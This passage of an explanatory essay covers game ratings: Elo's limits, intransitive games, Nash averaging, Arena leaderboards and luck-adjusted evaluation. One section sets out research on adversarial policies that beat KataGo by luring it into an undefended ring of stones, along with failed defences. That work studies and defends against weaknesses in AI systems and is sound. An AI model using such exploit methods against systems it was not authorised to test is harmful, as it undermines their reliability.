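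In a game that fits the model, we can measure what a player adds independently of the opponent, but the measure depends on the game. If we lengthen the track so that the token starts ten steps from each end, A's odds against B rise from (3/2)⁵ to (3/2)¹⁰, and A wins 98.3% of games. Every rating gap doubles, putting A 1,908 points above an idle player and B 1,204, although the players haven't changed. A chess player and a Go player who each lead their opponents by 300 points therefore win equally often against those opponents, but we can't infer from their leads which of the two is more capable.

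### Draws

The Elo formula counts a draw as half a win, so frequent draws limit how large a rating lead can be. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) puts the share of draws at up to 65–75% among elite human players and 95% among the top engines. If 95% of games are drawn and the better engine wins all the others, it scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 points. That is the largest lead it can have at that share of draws, however much better it is.

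Unbalanced openings, like those in TCEC matches, can produce a much larger gap. In the forum thread *Dragon 2.6 elo so far* (2021), the user lkaufman explains that if White starts close to a winning position, a slightly better engine might always win with White and draw with Black. It would then score 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points. The same results can also give different leads depending on how we count draws. Stockfish's 59 to 41 score against Reckless in the 2026 final corresponds to a lead of 63 points, but if we count only its 41 wins and 23 losses, the lead is 100 points.

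The same problem has affected official ratings in correspondence chess, where players can analyse with engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) examined games from 2016 to 2022 between players rated exactly 50 points apart. The odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating. But the Elo formula gives the favourite an expected score of 57% in all these games, which is impossible once more than 86% of them are drawn. The International Correspondence Chess Federation commissioned the paper's author to develop a replacement for its Elo-based system, partly because draws gave so little information about the players.

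### Gaps that do not add up

If A's odds of beating B are 3 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 2 to 1, the Elo model requires A's odds of beating C to be 6 to 1. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that when the actual odds don't multiply this way, Elo ratings can rank players wrongly, even if the players have a clear order of strength.

Suppose each pair of the three players in their example plays 100 games. Player 1 beats both of the others 60 to 40, and player 2 beats player 3 90 to 10. Player 1 is the best in the sense of beating everyone, but player 2 has the most wins, with 130 to player 1's 120 and player 3's 50. When every pair plays equally often, fitted Elo ratings always rank players by total wins. Here the ratings put player 2 about 25 points above player 1, which implies a 46% win rate for player 1 against player 2 instead of the actual 60%.

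Without player 3, player 1 would be rated 70 points higher than player 2. So a third player's results can reverse which of two players is rated higher. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a related problem in which adding near-copies of a player to the pool can quickly make Elo's predictions worse.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. The log-odds of a win by player i over player j are then

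v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j).

A consistent player wins more reliably against weaker opponents and loses more reliably to stronger ones. A test of the method on human play used 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess and 1.7 million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. The chess results showed a clear order from strongest to weakest among pairs of players who had met more than 80 times. The StarCraft results looked less orderly, even among pairs with more than 200 games.

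In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model, on which Elo ratings are based, against eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and votes on language models. For most of these, they fitted ratings to a random part of the games and checked whether those ratings improved predictions for the rest, beyond what a fresh fit to the rest could achieve. If the model were true, the earlier ratings would add nothing except by chance. They did improve predictions, and the tests rejected the model for all eight sets, with p-values of 0.001 or less.

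They then compared how well different methods predict the result of the next game from earlier ones. Elo or one of two close relatives, Glicko and TrueSkill, had the smallest error in seven of the eight sets, ahead of methods that allow for more complicated relationships between players. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, with 27 competitors and more than 4,000 games each. More flexible methods have more numbers to estimate, and most players haven't played enough games for the extra numbers to improve predictions.

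These two findings are compatible because a slightly wrong model can still predict well, and the chess data contain more than 11 million games, enough to reveal even a small departure from the model. But a model that predicts typical games well may still rank players incorrectly. Tang and colleagues warn that with arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can fail to rank players consistently even when a clear ranking exists.

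### Ratings of language models

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two models, and votes for one or for a tie. The site then fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes.

The order at the top can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues developed a fast way to find the votes whose removal would most change a ranking, then refitted the ratings without them. In a set of 57,477 votes from the time of GPT-4, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of these votes, the model in second place had lost to one ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect because the correction to a rating is proportional to how unexpected the result was. In MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Because the method searches for the most damaging votes,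 the result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, not that their ratings were far off.

Voters also disagree about what makes an answer good, which is a more serious difficulty. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They report that 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter preferred the other model in the same pair. This is weaker evidence of conflict than it sounds, because 72% of the votes would also cancel if everyone had the same tastes and the better model had a 64% chance of winning each vote.

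The comparison between languages is more convincing. When Moondra and colleagues fitted separate ratings for each language, the models' ratings spread much further apart than when they grouped votes at random. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, ranked last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Five different rankings predicted 96% of votes to within a chosen error, compared with 21% for the single global ranking. The researchers also note that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on the Arena website in May 2026. From this gap, they calculate a 53% chance that the first model would beat the fiftieth, but the Elo formula gives 57%.

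Some of the spread within languages may come from small samples. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that sparse comparisons can produce extreme ratings, which differed from the global human ratings by an average of 355 points in Persian and 334 in Italian. A softer version of the fit reduced this error by 74–85% in every language. But the error is measured against the global ratings as if they were correct, so any real difference between Persian speakers and everyone else would count as error.

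Replacing the voters also changes the ratings. *JudgeArena* (2026) had a language model judge 2,000 Arena comparisons between 20 models. The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points, slightly more than the gap between the highest and lowest rated of the top 50 models.

Ties between models mean something different from draws in chess. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that they depend more on the question than on how close the models' ratings are. Two models of very different ability may both answer an easy question correctly. Across three sets of votes and four rating methods, leaving ratings unchanged after a tie made predictions more accurate by a relative 1–3%.

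To save effort, evaluators sometimes compare every model with a single reference model, or anchor. The anchor is then every model's only opponent, so the choice of anchor affects more than the zero point. In the token game, players of strength 3 and 4 would beat an idle anchor in 99.6% and 99.9% of games, so it would take thousands of games to tell them apart. Against an anchor of strength 3, they would win 50% and 81%. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared rankings from different anchors with the ranking from a full set of comparisons. The correlation ranged from 0.905 to 0.957 among a dozen of the anchors, where 1 means the same order.

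### Ratings and computing power

If Elo ratings measure something about the players themselves, we might expect them to depend on what goes into making a player. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, tested this with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 programs by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Each pairing of versions played 1,024 games, with each version taking black in half of them. Jones assigned a rating of zero to perfect play, which another program, MoHex, could achieve on all these boards.

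The best ratings stayed flat until training used enough computation to improve on random play. They then rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and levelled off at perfect play. While ratings were rising, a player trained with twice as much computation as its opponent was rated about 150 points higher, which gives it a 70% chance of winning. Jones rounds this to two-thirds.

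Jones compares his Hex result with a simple game that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to him. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as their opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time, because the highest number is equally likely to be any of the draws. This is the Bradley–Terry model with computation as strength, so a tenfold increase in computation adds 400 Elo points. Jones calls the resemblance to Hex serendipity, given how little evidence there is.

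Ratings also depend on the size of the board. Jones writes that the distance from random to perfect play grows by 500 points with each step in board size, although his fitted parameters imply 270. He calls this distance a property of the game rather than of the players. The longer track in the token game also widened the range of ratings, but the players' strengths stayed the same. A larger Hex board, however, also gives a program a harder problem to learn, and reaching perfect play takes about seven times as much computation.

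In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) later found similar patterns in AlphaZero programs trained on Connect Four and Pentago. The programs' Elo ratings rose with the logarithm of computation, and also with the logarithm of network size when training could run as long as needed. Neumann and Gros pointed out that a logarithmic rise in Elo is a power law in Bradley–Terry strength, a connection that *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also uses. Jones's figure of 500 points per tenfold increase in computation means that strength grows roughly as computation to the power 1.25.

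Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades while computers became exponentially faster. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Edward Felten took this as an example of exponential inputs leading to less than exponential improvement. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in quality.

Felten agreed that exponentiating the ratings gives a scale, which he called ExpElo, that yields the same predictions from ratios instead of differences. On that scale, a gain of 50 Elo points a year becomes growth of 33% a year. He still considered Elo more natural, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only rank players by ability, so any numerical measure of their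 quality is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that error rate is a natural measure for tasks such as image recognition.

The officials' choice shows that Elo is convenient, not that skill itself grows in a straight line. ExpElo is no better justified as a measure of skill. In the token game, when the number in the rules is 3, it gives A a strength of 243 compared with an idle player, or 59,049 on the longer track. But Liedes's objection goes slightly too far, since we can learn more from results than the order of the players. Each year's chess program would score about 57% against the previous year's, whichever scale we use. Felten also expected the growth to stop within a few years, as programs approached perfect play.

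### Whether strength is only a difference

Only rating differences affect the Elo model's predictions, so within the model no set of results could refute the claim that a player's power consists entirely of its rating differences from other players. This does not show that the claim is true, because win–loss results between opposed outcome pumps could not refute the equivalent claim either, even though each pump had a definite strength.

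Hamilton and colleagues describe a way to arrive at the Bradley–Terry model without any contest. Two students take the same test, and we record only the cases in which exactly one of them passes. Suppose Ann's odds of passing are 4 to 1 and Ben's are 2 to 1. Ann alone passes with probability 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15, and Ben alone with probability 1/5 × 2/3 = 2/15, so Ann is the one who passes in two-thirds of the recorded cases. A harder test that divides both students' odds by ten lowers Ann's chance of passing from 80% to 29% and Ben's from 67% to 17%, but Ann is still the one who passes in two-thirds of the recorded cases. Her lead is 120 Elo points on both tests. Each student has a pass rate that doesn't depend on the other student, but someone who saw only the comparisons couldn't work it out.

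Votes on language models resemble this test more than they resemble chess. Neither model has access to the other's answer or acts to make it worse, so the quality of each answer doesn't depend on the other. In Hex the opponent does interfere, but the computation that went into a program is still a property of that program alone, and it predicts the rating over much of the range.

An Elo rating of 954 points means nothing until we name the reference player and the game. Even the difference between two players' ratings can depend on who else is in the pool, which makes it a poor account of what optimization power is. For example, player 1 can lead player 2 by 70 points until player 3 joins, and then trail by 25, even though neither has become stronger or weaker and player 1 still wins 60% of the games between them.

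## Games in which no single strength number exists

Suppose A beats B in 70% of their games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Players who form such a circle are called intransitive. No set of ratings can put the favourite higher in all three matches. A would have to be rated above B and B above C, which puts A above C, but C usually beats A.

If every pair plays equally often, the three players end up with equal Elo ratings, and the Elo formula predicts 50% for every match. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) explains that this happens because Elo ratings settle once each player's predicted total score equals their actual total. A averages 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 point from one game against each opponent, and equal ratings predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point, so the totals match even though both predictions are wrong.

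Changing the schedule changes the ratings, even if the players stay the same. If A and B play each other twice as often as the other pairs do, A's rating settles 28 points above C's and 56 above B's, although C still beats A in 70% of their games.

### Splitting a table of results

In the Elo model, odds multiply along a chain of players, so log-odds add. The three log-odds around a loop from A to B to C and back to A then sum to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues show that ratings can exactly reproduce a table of results if and only if the log-odds around every loop of three players sum to zero. In the 70% circle, each match contributes 1.22 bits, so the sum is about 3.7 bits.

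Any table of log-odds splits into a part made of rating differences and a remainder, called the cyclic part. A player's rating is the average of their log-odds against everyone in the table, counting zero against themselves. Suppose A beats B with odds of 16 to 1, B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, and C beats A with odds of 2 to 1. In bits, these log-odds are 4, 1 and 1.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
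|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the rating differences from the actual log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

| Match | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B against C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C against A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ratings alone name the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The two parts are perpendicular in the geometric sense, so their squares add up: 6 for the rating differences and 12 for the cyclic part make 18 for the whole table. By that yardstick, two-thirds of this small game is cyclic. (Ratings fitted in the usual way put A only 66 Elo points above C, whereas the average gives 1 bit, or 120 points. The two methods always agree when there is no cyclic part, but they can differ when there is one.)

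The split into ratings and a cyclic part is unique. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that with m players, the cyclic part takes (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent numbers to describe, while the ratings take m − 1. For three players, the cyclic part takes one number and the ratings take two. For 100 players, they take 4,851 and 99, so the cyclic part can vary in many more ways than the ratings, but this count doesn't measure how large the cycles are in a real game.

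The name "cyclic part" is also misleading. In the previous section's example, where the best of three players did not have the most wins, the players have a clear order. Yet the split gives them a cyclic part of 1.06 bits per match, almost as much as the 70% circle has. A large cyclic part therefore shows that Elo fits badly, but to find out whether there is a real cycle, we have to check who beats whom. Bertrand and colleagues avoid fixing the ratings in advance. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that their decomposition has at most one transitive component, alongside possibly many cyclic ones.

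To predict results despite cycles, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player a rating and a point in a plane. If player i has coordinates (c, d) and player j has (c′, d′), then i's log-odds against j are the rating difference plus cd′ − dc′. Three equally rated players, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.19, exactly reproduce the cycle in which each player beats the next 70% of the time.

They tested the extended ratings on published results for eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo beat a second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three matches, while the extended ratings predicted the right one in all three. A closer fit was expected because the extension adds two numbers per player to describe only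 28 pairings. But no set of single ratings could have predicted all three favourites correctly.

### Nash averaging

A rating averaged over a pool of players depends on who is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine three players, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99 times in 100. All three have a rating of zero. If an identical copy of C is added, A falls by 200 Elo points because it usually loses to both copies, and B rises by 200 because it usually beats both. The resulting 400-point gap corresponds to odds of 10 to 1 that B beats A, although A still beats B 99 times in 100.

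The proposed remedy, Nash averaging, uses a second, imaginary game. Two managers each pick a player from the table, at random if they wish, and each manager's payoff is the log-odds of their own pick beating the other's. This game is zero-sum and has an equilibrium mixture of players that no pick can beat on average. If there are several, the method uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. A player's Nash average is their average log-odds of beating a player drawn from that mixture.

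In the worked table above, the mixture is one-sixth A, one-sixth B and two-thirds C. Against it, A averages 4 × 1/6 − 1 × 2/3 = 0, and B and C also average zero. Under Nash averaging, all three therefore tie, whereas the ratings put A 2 bits ahead of B. In the example with two copies of C, the copies share C's weight, so every score stays at zero.

Without cycles, the method adds no new information. Among token-game players of strengths 1 to 4, it puts all the weight on the player of strength 4, so a player of strength 3 scores −2.1 bits, its log-odds against that player.

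The scores can jump, however, when the results barely change. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and all score zero. If A wins 50.1% instead, A beats everyone and takes all the weight, and B drops to 2 bits below A, or about 240 Elo points. B's score therefore depends on the result between A and C, and it would take a very long match between them to tell the two cases apart.

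Balduzzi and colleagues list other weaknesses of the method. It can't distinguish two opponents if every player in the table does equally well against both. It doesn't let users choose the weights, though they may have good reasons to prefer different ones. It is also adversarial, which doesn't suit every purpose. They also applied the method to 20 players, most of them learning programs, on 54 Atari video games, with the games weighted at equilibrium to form the hardest mixture. The human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that the programs' apparent lead, as of 2018, came from a collection with too few games that test human skills. Someone who cares about all 54 games equally could reject that conclusion without disputing any of the scores.

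### The spinning-top hypothesis

How much cycles matter in practice depends on the skill level at which they occur. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that in the games people enjoy playing, cycles are most common at middling skill. The paper represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is general strength and width is the amount of cycling among strategies of similar strength. The middle is wide because beginners can improve in many styles that counter one another. The top is narrow because the best players have fewer good styles to choose from, and the bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything.

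*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proves that the middle of the top, where strategies beat one another in cycles, can be enormously wide. In Go, two players can fill their own halves of the board without capturing anything, and the order in which they place the stones can carry about 1,000 bits of information. Strategies can therefore use their opening moves to announce a code name. Each reads the other's name and looks up the winner in a prearranged table, and the loser resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Even noughts and crosses allows 47 strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't allow code names, because the first move decides the game.

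Nobody would play such strategies seriously, and the proof doesn't show that the top is narrow, so Czarnecki and colleagues tested that with experiments. They built about 1,000 players for each game from two standard search methods, varying the search depth and random seed, and added some players that try to lose. After playing them against each other, they computed an equilibrium mixture and put every player that appears in it into a first cluster. They then removed that cluster and repeated the procedure until no players were left. A large cluster indicates cycling at that level of strength. In the token game, each cluster would contain a single strength, while in the 70% circle all three players would fall into one cluster.

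In all nine real games they examined, the clusters were largest in the middle. (The StarCraft II players came from DeepMind's AlphaStar training instead of this sampling.) Games invented for theory behaved differently. In Blotto, where two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing toward the top. *JiangJun* (2023) later found the expected shape in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with much stronger cycling at middle ratings.

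These tests are limited as evidence about contests because a cluster can contain only players in the sample, and players built from ordinary search aren't designed to defeat one particular opponent. The Go board in the experiment was also only 3 × 3. Czarnecki and colleagues do warn that a learning program may find a weak strategy that happens to beat its current opponents, and they note that human players found such exploits against OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2.

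### A novice that beats a superhuman program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such a strategy on the full 19 × 19 board against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new program, the adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network without limit but had no access to the network's weights.

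The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing early, the adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place. The second adversary was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo and found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo fails to defend. The table shows how often it beat the ordinary KataGo. A "visit" is one step of the search that KataGo performs before each move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

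| KataGo's search per move | None | 4,096 visits | 1 million visits | 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games played | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Won by the adversary | 100% | 97.3% | 82% | 72% |

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at a disadvantage in those games because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this weakened its play much.

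The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. The adversary's 97.3% win rate would put it 623 Elo points above KataGo, and the amateurs who beat it would have to be rated even higher.

The attack that worked against KataGo's latest network also worked well against one from a quarter of the way through training, but not against a still earlier and weaker one. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, though even that is remarkable for a novice. A Go expert on the team then studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack unaided, winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server. He also won after giving it nine free moves at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat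 anyone.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023, KataGo won 94% of games against the original adversary even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved version, and the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

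In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions and added two of their own. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The other was a Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that KataGo uses. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

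| Defence | Search per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences did help. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. One adversary trained from an early checkpoint beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that resisting any fixed attack takes little computation, and that in the nine rounds the search for attacks used 18 times as much as the defence. But every defended program often lost to some adversary trained against it, usually through a variation on the same weakness. A version of KataGo trained with practice positions also had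 an unrelated weakness, which another adversary used to win 91% of games at 512 visits.

More recent work has improved the networks but has not settled the question. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) combines KataGo's type of network with transformer layers, and the resulting network defends better against the original adversary than the plain one does. A newly trained adversary would be a harder test than this fixed one. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as an example of how superhuman programs can fail.

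### Power relative to a population

In the token game, a single number describes what a player adds against any opponent. KataGo has no such number in Go, because whether it does better than an amateur depends on the opponent. Replacing an amateur with KataGo raises the chance of beating a professional from almost nothing to near certainty, but lowers the chance of beating the adversary from better than even to about 3%.

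In such games, optimization power has to be either a function of the opponent or an average over a stated population of opponents. In the 70% circle, A wins 60% of its games if three-quarters of its opponents are copies of B and the rest are copies of C, and 40% if those proportions are swapped. If KataGo beats everyone except the adversary, it wins 99% of its games when one opponent in a hundred is the adversary, and 51% when half of them are.

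Nash averaging chooses the weights by a rule, but the rule still needs a pool of players. KataGo, a professional and the adversary form a cycle in which each tends to lose to one of the others, so in a pool of these three, all score zero whatever the exact odds. The tie reflects this cycle, but someone choosing a partner to analyse games with would learn very little from it.

One could argue that KataGo has a definite strength despite a narrow flaw, and this view has good support. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. Finding the main one took more than 2,000 days of computing on a high-end graphics processor. Almost any pool of ordinary opponents would give KataGo a rating that predicts its results well.

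But the flaw is hard to remove. It appears in several independently trained programs and in two types of network, and it has persisted through repeated attempts to train it away. Ordinary players almost never create the positions that KataGo misjudges, but the adversary aims for them in every game. KataGo's average performance against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against one that can study it beforehand.

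Wang and colleagues regard their result as evidence against the claim that play becomes more transitive as skill increases. Defenders of the spinning top hypothesis could answer that KataGo, though superhuman, may still be far from the highest possible skill. This would preserve the hypothesis but make it less useful, because we could no longer assume that cycles are unimportant among the strongest existing players.

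The reply about flaws doesn't work for the 70% circle. Each of the three players regularly loses to one of the others, and there is no reason to call one of those losses a defect and the rest normal play. In Go, "flaw" at least has a clear meaning, because a perfect player would have saved the ring of stones.

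## Perfect play as a standard that needs no opponent

We call KataGo's lost ring of stones a flaw by comparing its moves with perfect play, which depends only on the rules of Go. We can judge a whole game the same way if we know the value of every position, which is the payoff to A if both sides play perfectly from there on.

The value begins as the value of the game and ends as the actual payoff, since at the end nothing remains to play. The difference between the two is the sum of all the changes along the way, and these have only three possible causes. A move by A can't raise the value, which already assumes A's best move, but a worse move lowers it. A move by B can't lower it, but a mistake raises it. A chance event, such as a roll of the dice, can change it in either direction, but the average change is zero because the value before the roll is the average of the values after it. So

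payoff to A = value of the game − A's errors + B's errors + luck.

In a game with four stones, players A and B take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A moves first. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player who faces three stones loses against good play, because whether they take one or two, the opponent can take the rest. A should therefore take one stone, leaving three. Suppose A takes two instead, B takes one, and A takes the last.

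| Event | Stones left | Value to A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | |
| A takes two | 2 | 0 | −1 (A's error) |
| B takes one | 1 | 1 | +1 (B's error) |
| A takes one | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The identity becomes 1 = 1 − 1 + 1 + 0. Each side erred once, and A won only because B did not take both remaining stones when it could have.

The token game has chance but no choices, so we have to add choices before we can apply the identity. Let each player use any strength up to 3 on each move. Perfect play is then to use 3 every time, and position i is worth i/10 to A. If B uses only 2 while A uses 3, the token moves A's way 60% of the time instead of 50%, which raises A's expected chance of winning by 0.02 per move. Over an average game of 19.2 moves, B's errors add up to 0.384. Adding this to the starting value of 0.5 gives the 88.4% we found earlier from the odds formula.

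In a single game, luck is the part of the result that errors don't account for. If A wins in five straight moves, B's errors account for 0.10 of the result and luck for 0.40. If A needs 35 moves, B's errors account for 0.70 and luck for −0.20, which means A won despite bad luck.

### Skill and luck in backgammon

The mathematician and backgammon theorist Zare (2000) writes the identity as "Final − Initial = Net Luck + Net Skill", where net skill is the difference between the two players' errors. He applied it to a one-point match that the program Jellyfish won against the program Snowie. On a scale where a win is +1 and a loss is −1, he estimated Jellyfish's net luck at 0.865, with a single double six contributing 0.481. That leaves 0.135 for Jellyfish's better play.

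Snowie's own analysis gave the opposite result. At its strongest setting, it found that Jellyfish had lost 0.98% of a match through errors and Snowie only 0.17%. Zare thought this was probably closer to the truth, since his own figure still contained a lot of noise from the dice. But he warned that the method is biased, because it would rate Snowie's imperfect play as perfect and rewards opponents for playing like Snowie.

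His estimate of luck avoids this bias by comparing each roll with the average of all possible rolls. Suppose Snowie rates a position at 0.2, but rates the positions after half the rolls at +1 and those after the other half at −1. Measuring luck from 0.2 gives +0.8 for a good roll and −1.2 for a bad one, so the luck doesn't average to zero. Measuring it from 0, the average of all the rolls, gives +1 and −1, which cancel out.

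Zare suggests that players could adjust the payout for luck after a match, in which case Jellyfish would collect only 0.135 of the stake. He calculates that a program expected to win 60% of its matches has a 15% chance of winning 12 or fewer out of 25. Under assumptions he considers plausible, adjusting for luck would put its score between 14 and 16 wins 88% of the time.

### Ratings from the quality of moves

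Chess has no dice, so if a game's result differs from the starting position's value under perfect play, someone must have made an error. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, points out that Elo ratings use only the results of games and the opponents' ratings. Playing 100 games in a year is a lot even for a professional, but it is a small sample next to the 1,200 responses a good election poll often needs. Each game contains dozens of moves, though, and engines much stronger than any human can evaluate all of them.

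Regan and Guy Haworth had published a rating method of this kind in 2011. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position, and a statistical model gives the probability that a player will choose each one. Two numbers describe how steeply this probability falls as the moves get worse. Regan and Haworth fitted these numbers to games by players with known Elo ratings, so they could convert any collection of moves into a rating on the Elo scale.

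Such a figure lets us compare players who have no opponents in common, even if they lived decades apart. It can also show when all players have improved together, which ordinary Elo ratings do not. Regan and Haworth found that a given rating had corresponded to about the same quality of play since the 1970s, although their data predate the neural-network engines of 2020. Regan also uses such measurements to detect cheating, by estimating how unlikely it is that a particular player would play so well.

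*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Mehmet Mars Seven, 2023) defines a "game intelligence" score based on both the result and the mistakes that a reference engine finds. Seven applied it to more than a billion chess moves, including over a million by 20 of the leading grandmasters in history. Magnus Carlsen scored highest in world championship games, and Stockfish scored highest in games between engines. However, the score depends on the opponent because it includes the result. According to the identity, a result reflects both players' errors, so a player can score higher simply because the opponent blundered.

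Both methods need an evaluator that plays better than the players it evaluates. The changes in value add up to the final result whatever values we assign to the intermediate positions, because those values cancel. But only true values guarantee that no move can improve a player's position. In Seven's data, some engines were stronger than the engine evaluating them, and their measured losses were negative, as if they had played better than perfectly.

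A perfect evaluator would also be less useful for chess than one might expect. Under perfect play every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so the evaluator would give the same score to a comfortable draw and a very difficult one. Engines do distinguish the two, because they evaluate positions on a fine scale. But a small advantage in a theoretically drawn position matters only because a player may make a mistake later. Ratings based on these evaluations therefore assume some level of player fallibility, even though they don't depend on a particular opponent.

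### Removing luck from poker results

In poker, luck can hide a large difference in skill. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, describe a hand in which Alice has two jacks and Bob has a six and a five. The first three public cards include two sixes. Bob wins a large pot, but Alice only matches his bet in the last round, where most players with her hand would have lost more. Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that Alice outplayed Bob, even though she lost nine small bets (a small bet is the fixed amount by which players can raise in the early rounds).

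The method starts from the actual winnings and corrects for each random event whose probabilities are known. The correction is the average estimated value over everything that could have happened, minus the estimated value after what did happen. Suppose Alice could expect to win 1 bet before the public cards appeared and to lose 4 bets afterwards. The correction adds 5 bets to her winnings. These corrections average zero however poor the value estimates are, so the corrected winnings still have the right average, and bad estimates only leave more noise. In a test of 70,000 hands, the method reduced the standard deviation from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand, so drawing the same conclusion without it would take 5.7 times as many hands.

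In *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, White and Bowling (2009) had a program learn the value estimates from earlier hands instead of asking an expert to design them. They split each player's winnings into skill, luck and the value of the starting position, and point out that each player's skill term includes every player's actions. Removing luck therefore doesn't separate Alice's good play from Bob's bad play.

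In 2015, the poker program Claudico lost to four professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet), a margin professionals consider huge. Yet luck still affected the outcome so much that, after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extended earlier methods to reduce the number of hands needed for a significant result.

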